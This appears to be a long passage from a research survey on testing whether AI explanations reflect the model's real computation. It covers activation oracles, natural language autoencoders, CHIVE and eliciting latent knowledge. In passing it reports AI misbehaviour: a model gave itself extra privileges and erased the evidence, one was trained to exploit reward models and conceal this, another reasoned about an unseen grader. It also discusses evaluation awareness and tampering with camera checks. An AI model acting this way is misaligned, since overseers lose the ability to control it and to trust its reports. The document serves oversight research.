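Eftekharizadeh's study of the expert's opinion is the most careful test so far of whether an explanation draws on a known cause of the answer. In the three main models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, the opinion swayed most answers, yet the explanations rarely gave it as a reason. The computation that writes the explanation may not use the opinion, or it may use the opinion without mentioning it, and the text would be the same in both cases.

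To separate these possibilities, Eftekharizadeh gave each model the question, the expert's opinion and an answer that agreed with the expert, then asked the model why it had chosen that answer. The answer stayed fixed, so an edit to the activations could change only the explanation. The main measure is how far an edit shifts the probabilities for the explanation's first word. A value of 1 means the edit shifts them as far as rewriting the prompt so that the expert names another wrong option would.

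Three kinds of evidence looked favorable at first. For each, Eftekharizadeh added a matched control without the information about which option the expert named:

| Favorable evidence | What else could produce it | Matched control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the opinion's effect on the explanation | Those components matter for any text | Random components of the same kind from the same layers | The top components had 1.85 times the effect of the random ones; the rule required 2 |
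| Activations from the answering run shift the explanation when patched in | Any foreign activation shifts it | Activations from a run in which the expert named another option | The shift was 0.194 with the original option and 0.189 with the other |
| A direction in the activations identifies the named option, and erasing it shifts the explanation | The fitting procedure produces such directions whatever the labels | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels | The scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the largest effect |

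The patching result was an artifact. The sentence with the expert's opinion had shifted the later words, so activations from one word were patched into another. After Eftekharizadeh corrected this, the difference between the two options was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Patching from a prompt in which the expert recommended a nonexistent option had a general effect about ten times that of the corrected patch, but it carried no information about the expert's choice either. A change in the explanation after patching can therefore reflect only a general disturbance.

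Eftekharizadeh took the search for a direction furthest, testing it on held-out questions in every model. A direction passes if three conditions hold:

- the interval for its effect excludes zero;
- the control's effect is less than half as large, even at the upper end of the 95% interval for that ratio;
- the control's own effect is close to zero, between −0.10 and 0.10.

In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the direction had no measurable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the direction's value with its value for another option had a statistically clear effect, but it was only about 0.01% as large as the effect of rewriting the prompt.

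The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.28% of the effect of rewriting the prompt. It was clearly larger than the effect of a random direction with the typical shape of the model's activations, the control many researchers would have used. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The two edits were about the same size, so a larger edit doesn't explain the control's effect. The scrambled labels did form a denser set of comparisons than the real ones, which makes the control a severe test but not a perfectly matched one.

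### One partial pass

Eftekharizadeh later added a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, which passed one of its two tests. Erasing the direction had no clear effect, but replacing its value with the value for another option shifted the explanation 0.047% as much as rewriting the prompt did. That shift exceeded both controls in all three repetitions.

The test may have passed for two other reasons. First, the replacement changed the activations about three times as much along the real direction as along the scrambled one, and about twelve times as much as along the random one. All the directions had the same length, but the size of an edit also depends on how far the activations differ along a direction. Second, the rewritten prompt changes both which option the expert names and whether the expert agrees with the answer the model is explaining, so the model may have responded only to the disagreement.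 Eftekharizadeh reported the pass without changing the rules afterwards, and didn't treat it as proof that the explanation used the expert's choice.

The verdict for the other models is only "not established", because their failures don't prove the opposite. Each edit changed one direction at one word position, or transferred whole components between runs, and could miss an influence that works through several positions together. The rule for choosing the layer also favored layers where the option was easiest to decode, which may not be where the model uses it.

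A tester should report a failed control in the same way. If the account includes the claim that the solver relied on ion counts, and the edit to the ion-count direction does no better than its control, that readout no longer supports the claim. An input or trace intervention could still support or refute it.

### Removing the note's direction

In the exam case, the tester could use the same method to measure the note's effect on the solver's answer. They collect activations from many other questions with a professor's note and find the direction that distinguishes notes in favor of B from notes in favor of other options. They then remove this direction while the solver answers the exam question. As a control, they scramble the labels, fit a new direction and remove that instead. (These figures are invented.)

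| Edit | Rate of B | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | |
| Remove the note's direction | 60% | −30 points |
| Remove the scrambled direction | 68% | −22 points |

Without the control, the tester would conclude that this direction accounts for 30 points of the note's influence. The scrambled direction reproduces 22 of them, or 73%, so only 8 points are specific to the note. The edit would fail Eftekharizadeh's rule, which requires the scrambled direction to reproduce less than half of the effect.

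Even the 8 points need many runs. With 100 runs per edit, the approximate 95% interval for the difference is

0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.68 × 0.32/100) = 0.08 ± 0.13,

which includes zero. With 1,000 runs per edit it would be 0.08 ± 0.04. The tester should also repeat the scrambling several times, since one scrambled direction may be unusually disruptive, and check that the edits are about the same size.

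Deleting the note from the prompt lowered the rate of B by 60 points, which shows that the note had a large influence even though this readout accounts for only 8 of those points. The tester still doesn't know where in the solver most of that influence lies.

### When agreement misleads

Agreement between the account and a measurement is weak evidence if the tester chose the measurement after reading the account. Five word positions in a 40-layer model give 200 places to measure. If each has a 5% chance of matching the account by accident, the tester can expect about ten false matches. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the direction for the expert's choice had a statistically clear effect on a preliminary set of questions, but the effect disappeared on the final set. The tester should use one set of questions to choose where to measure and what threshold to apply, then run the test once on another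 set.

Vague feature labels also make agreement too easy. A feature labelled "chemistry" fits any account of the exam answer. Narrower labels can mislead too, because a feature can have several unrelated meanings. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately included some features like this in their groups, and one in their Michael Jordan group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Before comparing a feature with the account, the tester should list inputs that should and should not activate it. For example, a feature for three ions should respond similarly to calcium chloride and magnesium chloride, but not to urea.

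The readout and the account can also share an error, especially if the same language model labels the features and writes the account. Suppose a feature responds to substances that melt ice on roads. Its strongest examples include calcium chloride and magnesium chloride, so the labelling model labels it "salts that release three ions". The explainer uses the same chemistry and writes that the solver counted three ions. The label and the account match, but both are wrong. The tester could expose the error by checking how the feature responds to sodium sulfate, which releases three ions but isn't a common road salt, and to table salt, which is a common road salt but releases two.

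## Testing accounts read directly from activations

Accounts that an explainer reads from the solver's activations are the hardest to check, because a reviewer can't read the activations too.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a reviewer's questions about a set of activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples, each pairing saved activations with the desired output. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain how the activations enter the oracle. Its prompt contains a row of placeholders followed by the question. At an early layer, a program adds one of the solver's activations, *h*, to the oracle's own activation, *r*, at each placeholder:

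*r*′ = *r* + *s* ‖*r*‖ *h*/‖*h*‖.

The double bars stand for length, and *s* is normally 1. The solver therefore contributes only a direction, scaled to the length of the oracle's activation.

The question put to an oracle can influence its answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to 10%. When asked to explain a solver's answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up a story about memorable brand names.

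A reviewer therefore needs to know which answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues compared five confidence measures on four oracles. Each solver was hiding one of 20 secret words. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

| Measure of confidence | AUROC on the four oracles |
|---|---|
| Relative probability of each of the 20 candidate words | 0.92 to 0.96 |
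| Probability of the word the oracle wrote | 0.67 to 0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72 to 0.89 |
| Probability of the label "very high" when asked about confidence | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.40 to 0.53 |

The number the oracle writes is useless. One oracle wrote "100" nearly every time. Scoring a list of candidates works best and also raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. In free text, the oracles often wrote generic words such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the right word.

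Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Confidence measured by agreement among samples at the standard sampling temperature was off by an average of 6 to 18 percentage points, and the written number was off by an average of 56 to 78.

In the exam case, the tester could have an oracle score a list of possible influences on the answer, such as the professor's note and the ion counts. But the oracle has to pick something from the list even if the real influence isn't on it, so the tester should add some influences known to be absent and see how much confidence the oracle assigns them.

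### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the method in May 2026. It uses two models built from copies of the solver. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training works as follows:

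1. Run the solver on ordinary text, record its activation *h* at one layer and word position, and scale it to length 1. The layer is usually about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. Give both models a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the text up to that position and lists the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write this list from *h*, and the reconstructor learns to produce *h* from the list.
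3. Insert a new activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word, and have the verbalizer write an account *z*.
4. Give only *z* to the reconstructor, which outputs its estimate *ĥ*.
5. Train the reconstructor to reduce the squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for accounts that lead to a small error. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style of the warm start.
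6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with many activations.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start alone reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

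The reward doesn't require an account to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The warm start makes the text readable, but it trains the verbalizer on Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking, and nobody has checked those guesses against the solver.

### Editing an account and steering with the difference

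Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' most direct check was to change an account and see whether the solver's behavior changed to match. They had Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's account already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the account. They then ran the original and edited accounts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break.

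If the addition was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on Haiku 3.5. The Haiku 3.5 test used the layer where earlier research had located the model's planning, so the choice of layer may explain the difference.

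An edit containing the word "mouse" may simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the accounts and added the resulting difference at one position in the prompt. This increased the share of odd numbers more than adding a random vector did, which is better evidence that the account describes something that affects the choice. But the behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. A random vector is also a weak control, as Eftekharizadeh's scrambled directions showed. A stricter control would be the difference produced by an equally large edit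 to an unrelated part of the account.

### Checking the text of the accounts

Four cheaper checks examine the accounts themselves:

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one claim and reconstruct again | Deleting true claims about the input raised the error more than deleting false ones | The results are too noisy to judge a single claim |
| Paraphrase the account, shuffle its points or translate it into French | Reconstruction became only slightly worse | This is evidence against a code hidden in the wording, but the content could still be false |
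| Look for the same claim at the nine preceding word positions | Claims that recurred were more often true | The verbalizer can repeat a mistake |
| Compare the account with sparse autoencoder features | The features broadly supported the accounts | Features are often too general to confirm a specific claim |

The truth checks cover only claims about the input text, which a reader can verify by reading it. They don't show how often claims about the solver's reasoning are true.

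### Measuring whether a solver suspects a test

Anthropic has used NLAs mainly to look for things that a model represents but doesn't mention, especially a suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 word positions from each of Opus 4.6's responses, had the NLA describe them, and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 accounts referred to a test. Nobody can observe whether the model really has the suspicion, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect it:

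- **The source of the conversation.** More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never expressed awareness in words. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the rate was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in real use of claude.ai.
- **The activations.** Adding a direction associated with being tested raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations in the main experiment, and subtracting it lowered it.
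- **The realism of the prompt.** Rewriting prompts to resemble real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though some of the differences were within the noise.

The results are all in the expected direction, but the percentages are hard to interpret. If one account in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 accounts would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. The measure can also miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In a blackmail scenario, it detected this suspicion less often than the model stated it, apparently because few of the 50 positions were near the relevant sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare conditions.

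Šekrst and Geld raise the more basic objection that an internal state that represented only that a prompt sounds artificial or is formatted like a benchmark would respond to all three changes in the same way. The experiments show that the NLA detects some difference between tests and real use, but not that the model believes it is being tested.

### NLAs in pre-deployment audits

Other findings from Anthropic's audits have independent support. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's accounts mentioned the language well before the model switched to it, and researchers then found training examples with translated prompts but untranslated replies. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The accounts suggested that the model had worked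 out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

Later audits used NLAs to investigate models' motives. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes two examples from Anthropic's reports. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLA accounts suggested that the model sometimes reasoned about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. In the other example, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. The removal was visible in the model's actions, but the interpretation that it was an attempt to avoid detection came from the NLA's accounts.

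There is usually no independent way to check such a motive. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 (the reports Anthropic publishes with its models) use interpretability tools on questions without a known answer, and present most of the examples with caveats. Anthropic advises reading NLA accounts for recurring themes and confirming findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

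Karvonen and colleagues also question whether the NLAs were needed to come up with the explanations in the published case studies. They described four of the behaviors to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, which predate the NLA paper, and asked for five possible causes of each. For every behavior, both models included the cause from the NLA's explanation among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. If a model can guess the right cause from the behavior alone, an account is valuable mainly when it helps a reviewer choose between competing guesses.

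### Claims without support in the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about details. For example, one account of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested accounts from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each account into claims and compared them with the text the solver had read. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the account contained three different invented names.

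These accounts were still informative. A language model given only the accounts answered 79% to 86% of questions about properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 97% of the time. The percentages of unsupported claims are not error rates for statements about the solver, because a claim can be correct without support in the text. For example, this method could count a correct claim that the solver plans to write "rabbit" as confabulation because the text doesn't support it.

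Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models with the original recipe and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Their confabulation index also includes writing defects such as contradictions and repetition. This result conflicts with the flat rate in the Claude NLAs, but the two studies used different models and judges, so it isn't clear how general the increase is.

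A tester can avoid relying on a judge by controlling what the activation could contain. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does this with stories built from templates. Each story gives a character's name, a place and an object before the point where the researchers record the activation, and an activity and an ending after that point. The solver has not yet processed the ending when it produces the activation, so any description of the ending in an account must be a guess.

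### Why squared error rewards useful falsehoods

The verbalizer's reward depends on how close the reconstruction is to the activation. Suppose the solver has read a passage about a Korean dynasty. If the account names a king who isn't in the passage, the name may still bring the reconstruction closer to the activation, and the verbalizer then earns a higher reward for a false claim.

Squared error also gives no credit for some true information. For activations of length 1, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² equals 2 − 2*h*·*ĥ*. If *μ* is the average of all activations that fit the account, the best possible reconstruction has an expected error of

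2 − 2‖*μ*‖.

The expected error depends only on the average of the activations consistent with the account. Lek and colleagues use an example with four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. The four average to zero, so the expected error is 2. A correct account of "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for the information.

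Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the account together with a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. If the true activation points right and the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up, "horizontal" rules out up and makes the noise easier to remove. The verbalizer's reward is minus the total error over many noise levels, from almost clean to almost pure noise, so saying "horizontal" now increases the reward.

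The new reward reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims in all three models:

| Solver | Anthropic's released NLA | Retrained with squared error | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The accounts remained about as useful for answering questions. But even in the best result, most claims lack support in the text, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA can still reward unsupported wording.

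### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that better reconstruction wouldn't solve the main problem. In their example, an account says that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and that the model is softening bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to recover the activation. Replacing the second with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction. An account can therefore identify the right state but be wrong about what that state does.

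*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version of this argument. A scoring model matched each account to its activation among 40 candidates 95.0% of the time. When the researchers made one claim in each account false, the model still succeeded 94.9% of the time. The false claim increased the reconstruction's error by 0.06 degrees, while using an account of another activation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

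The geometry explains why the increase was so small. Let *e* be the error before the change and *d* the movement that the false claim causes. The new squared error is

‖*e* + *d*‖² = ‖*e*‖² + 2*e*·*d* + ‖*d*‖².

The movement was almost at right angles to the existing error (87.8 degrees at one position), so the middle term was close to zero. The last term is tiny if the movement is small. A single false claim by the verbalizer therefore barely increases the error.

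The steering experiments provide the best reply to Šekrst and Geld. Changing "reward" to "penalty" changed the account's description of the numbers' role, and the model's choices shifted in the expected direction, so the wording did more than point to a state. Šekrst and Geld answer that the edited word selected a different region of activations, and that the steering, not the reconstruction score, showed what this region does. They add that the model may have responded to the added vector much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. In that case, the state affects the choice but needn't be a belief about rewards.

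Both sides can accept the test that Šekrst and Geld propose. The tester edits one claim about what a state does and reconstructs an activation from each version. If the reconstruction barely changes, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the claim. If it changes, the tester adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the solver's activation and checks whether the solver behaves as the claim implies. For the exam question, the tester could change "the solver is following the professor's note" to "the solver is ignoring the professor's note". Both versions mention the professor, so if the solver then chose B less often, it would be hard to attribute the drop to the mention alone. The tester should repeat this on questions where the professor favors another option, to rule out that the added vector just makes B less likely.

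### Examples instead of descriptions

Another kind of explainer writes examples of text that should produce a given activation. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, call theirs a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM). It receives a direction *v* and writes a short text *x*. Its score is the best match between *v* and the solver's activations at any word position *t* in that text:

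score = max over *t* of cos(*v*, *h*ₜ(*x*)).

Anyone with the solver's weights can check an example, but not a description, by running the solver on it once. Training uses the same check, so the reward doesn't depend on a second model that learns to interpret the text.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained one MAEM for Qwen3.6-27B. For new activations from ordinary text, a single example from the MAEM reached an average cosine of 0.80, after they subtracted the component that all activations share. The best match in a 10-million-token collection of text reached 0.60. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol read eight examples and chose the concept behind a direction from ten options. It was right for 95.8% of the directions with the MAEM's examples, 92.8% with an NLA's accounts and 61.4% with passages from the collection.

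The method has clear gaps. Eight examples activated the intended sparse autoencoder feature in 89% of cases, but the MAEM never activated 6.5% of the features. The researchers also gave the MAEM directions from models with a hidden trigger. It named the trigger in 69% of samples when the trigger was a topic such as Norway or violins, but never when it was a three-digit code.

A successful example proves that the text produces the activation. A reader still has to work out what several examples have in common and can get that wrong, just as a labelling model can describe a road-salt feature as one that counts ions. The examples also don't show what the state does in the solver's computation, so Šekrst and Geld's objection applies to this method too.

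### Whether an account adds anything to the transcript

Reviewers usually have the solver's input and output, so an account read from activations should add information they couldn't get from those. Bazzani and Mossing tested this by asking Qwen3-8B about a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. Qwen answered more accurately from an NLA's accounts of Qwen's activations than from the original text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the accounts may not help a stronger reader much.

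The NLA was less promising on a question closer to the exam case. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the NLA's account whether the mark had caused the mistake. Scores on this task didn't rise after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and changes to the NLA didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt.

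### CHIVE

Karvonen and colleagues asked the same question about a much wider range of behavior. Their system, called CHIVE, finds unexpected behavior and looks for its cause by editing prompts:

1. A solver answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags a surprising behavior, and writes a yes-or-no question for counting how often it occurs.
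3. An investigating agent edits the prompt in about 5 to 15 ways, gets 30 new responses each time, and counts again.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program with a function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, evidently because it relied on the inputs' names instead of the arithmetic. When the agent renamed the inputs *a* and *b*, Gemma misstated the range in only 1 of 30 responses. With the names "upper" and "lower", it did so 57% of the time. Removing the rest of the program made no real difference.

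Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims for a predictor to judge. Each claim was that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They used edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points as true claims and edits that had changed it by at most 15 as false ones. The predictor always saw the transcript. In three of the four conditions it could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. It couldn't run the solver on an edited prompt, since that would reveal the answer. These are the AUROCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

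| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with more queries, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

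The predictors did use the tools. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. In one case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc" although the user hadn't named a channel, because it had copied the name from another tool's default setting. The NLA's accounts were about famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

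The main problem seems to be that accounts rarely connect a cause with its result. For 479 claims in which the edit did change the behavior, a judge found the cause stated explicitly in the NLA's accounts for only three (0.6%). Weaker clues were more common, but adding them to the predictions from the transcript raised the AUROC by just 0.001. In the exam case, an NLA's account might mention both a professor and option B, but not whether the note led to the choice.

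### Why the tools do better in auditing games

The same kinds of tools have also helped in auditing games, in which an agent investigates a model with a planted secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known flaws in the models that score AI responses during training, and to conceal this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because scoring models supposedly prefer it. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools.

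This is an advantage, with two caveats. The researchers built the NLA from the altered model, whose weights already contained the planted information about scoring models, so the verbalizer could have supplied some of that information without reading it from the activations. They also added a clause to the grading rules that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the earlier rules had undervalued it.

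Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the cause lies. A planted secret shows up in the activations as something that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as a hidden word or a mention of scoring models in a request for an omelette recipe. An agent can succeed just by noticing it. In CHIVE's cases, the prompt contains the cause along with many other possible causes, and the agent has to work out which one mattered.

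CHIVE covers only behavior that an edited prompt can explain. A tester can investigate such behavior without reading activations, for roughly $1 to $2 per case in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments. Tools that read activations are more valuable for questions that editing a prompt can't settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of a test changed what a model did. Their failure on the easier questions is a reason to trust them less on these harder ones, but it doesn't prove that they fail on both. The activations may also contain the information in a form that current tools don't report.

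### Training a solver to predict the effect of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They showed a model its own transcript and one claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. Qwen3-8B learned from 36,824 claims based on investigations by Opus. Qwen3.5-397B learned from 40,368 claims based on its own investigations, so its improvement can't be explained by learning from a stronger model.

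On claims from new investigations, both models came within 0.03 of the AUROC that Opus 4.8 reached from the transcript alone. The training also carried over to planted hints, which it hadn't targeted. One test used exam questions with cues such as a professor's opinion and asked the model whether its answer would change without the cue. Before training, Qwen3-8B said yes 99% of the time, whether or not the cue had mattered. Afterwards it said yes in 83% of cases where the cue had mattered and 53% where it hadn't. For the larger model, the figures were 45% and 1%, so a reviewer could take its "yes" seriously but not its "no".

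The models don't seem to have learned this through introspection. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, and did the same with claims about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* had found an advantage in self-prediction for the same two models in tests with hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that it may take more data to appear across such varied behavior.

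Training the models to write full explanations was less successful. The larger model's accuracy at recognizing when a hint had influenced its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve. On CHIVE's other cases, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because their specific claims about the effects of edits were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues had found that models' explanations helped predictors, but they took most of their questions from tables of records, where the possible reasons are few and clearly labelled.

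## What happens when the explainer is trained on the test

A developer can use any fidelity score as a training reward. After that training, a high score is weaker evidence that the explainer's account matches the solver's computation, because the explainer may have learned to score well in a way that has little to do with the solver.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, which corresponds to the solver, predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine, but the solver could hardly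 have predicted it without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation.

The owner therefore adds an explainer, called a reporter, that has access to the solver's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can grade the answers only if they know what happened, so the training questions come from simple scenes. Two very different reporters would get all of them right:

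- The direct translator finds out from the solver's internal state whether the diamond is there, and reports that.
- The human simulator takes only the video and the actions, and reports what a person who saw them would believe.

In simple scenes the person is right, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and get the same reward. Their answers differ when the camera shows a diamond that is gone, but nobody can grade those answers. When graders occasionally make mistakes, the human simulator reproduces those mistakes and scores higher than the direct translator.

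Kim and Lee's translator has a similar freedom, since its reward depends on whether it convinces a verifier. The experiments in earlier sections are better protected, because a tester who deletes the professor's note measures its effect rather than guessing it. But an explainer trained on such experiments could still learn to report what the tester usually finds. If testers always delete notes and never reorder the options, the explainer can ignore the order of the options without losing reward.

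### Proposed remedies

Christiano and colleagues go through a series of training methods and look for any possible case in which each would still produce the human simulator. These are some of them:

| Proposal | Why it might help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and grades the answers | The operator knows about tampering that an observer would miss | The reporter simulates a more thorough person, who still misses tampering that no person understands |
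| AI assistants teach the graders more about the world | People can grade harder cases | Teaching people everything the solver has learned may cost far more than training the solver did |
| Penalize complex reporters | Simulating a person requires a model of everything the person knows | If the solver's own model of the world is big enough, translating it is even more complex |
| Penalize slow reporters | The direct translator can reuse results that the solver has already computed | Simulating a person may be quick on the training questions |
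| Penalize reliance on the last steps of the solver's computation | The human simulator needs the finished video | It may be clear that nobody will notice a theft before it is clear whether the theft will happen |
| Penalize reporters that would work with many different solvers | The human simulator needs only the video, which any solver could supply | The reporter checks that it has the expected solver and talks nonsense if it doesn't |
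| Penalize answers that are inconsistent across similar scenes | The human simulator reports tampering only where a person would see it | The reporter learns to make its answers look consistent |

They are most hopeful about penalizing slow reporters, because a clever choice of training questions might make simulating a person expensive enough.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 further proposals submitted to a prize contest. One idea was to penalize a reporter whose answers jump when the solver's state has barely changed. For example, if a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera slightly faster each time, the human simulator reports a theft until the screen goes up between two frames, then abruptly stops. But a solver might store facts as something like sentences, where a small change such as adding "not" reverses the meaning, and then even an honest reporter's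 answers would jump.

Another popular proposal was to reward the reporter if its answers help a second AI model, usually to guess the solver's activations. Natural language autoencoders now use essentially this design. The Alignment Research Center objected that a reporter could pass information to the second model through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions that people can't check. Paraphrasing the explanations hardly affected the reconstructions of Anthropic's autoencoders, which is evidence against the first problem. The unsupported details that Lek and colleagues found in such accounts look more like the second problem.

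Each of these counterexamples shows only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible failure, because they want methods that keep working however capable the solver becomes. Anyone judging an explainer today also needs experiments to find out how likely the failure is.

*Introspective Coupling* provides some encouraging evidence, because its models' explanations followed their behavior as it changed. Training included a second term that kept the models' behavior close to the original. Where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the models' explanations matched the new behavior 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks. On questions with hints, the researchers also swapped activations between runs, one layer and word position at a time. Swaps that changed the answer also tended to change the explanation, with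 a correlation of 0.89. Without the second term, the correlation was 0.53 and the explanations fitted the old behavior better. A direct translator would be expected to show this link between answer and explanation, but so would a model that just answers the question again without the hint.

### Counterfactual simulation training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned simulatability into a reward. They train the trace that a model writes before its answer, so the solver and the explainer are the same model. Each round of training works as follows:

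1. Pair each two-option question with a second version. In the hint setting, the original contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the second version doesn't. In the general setting, a language model writes a related question, and the researchers keep it only if the solver and the predictor disagree about the right answer.
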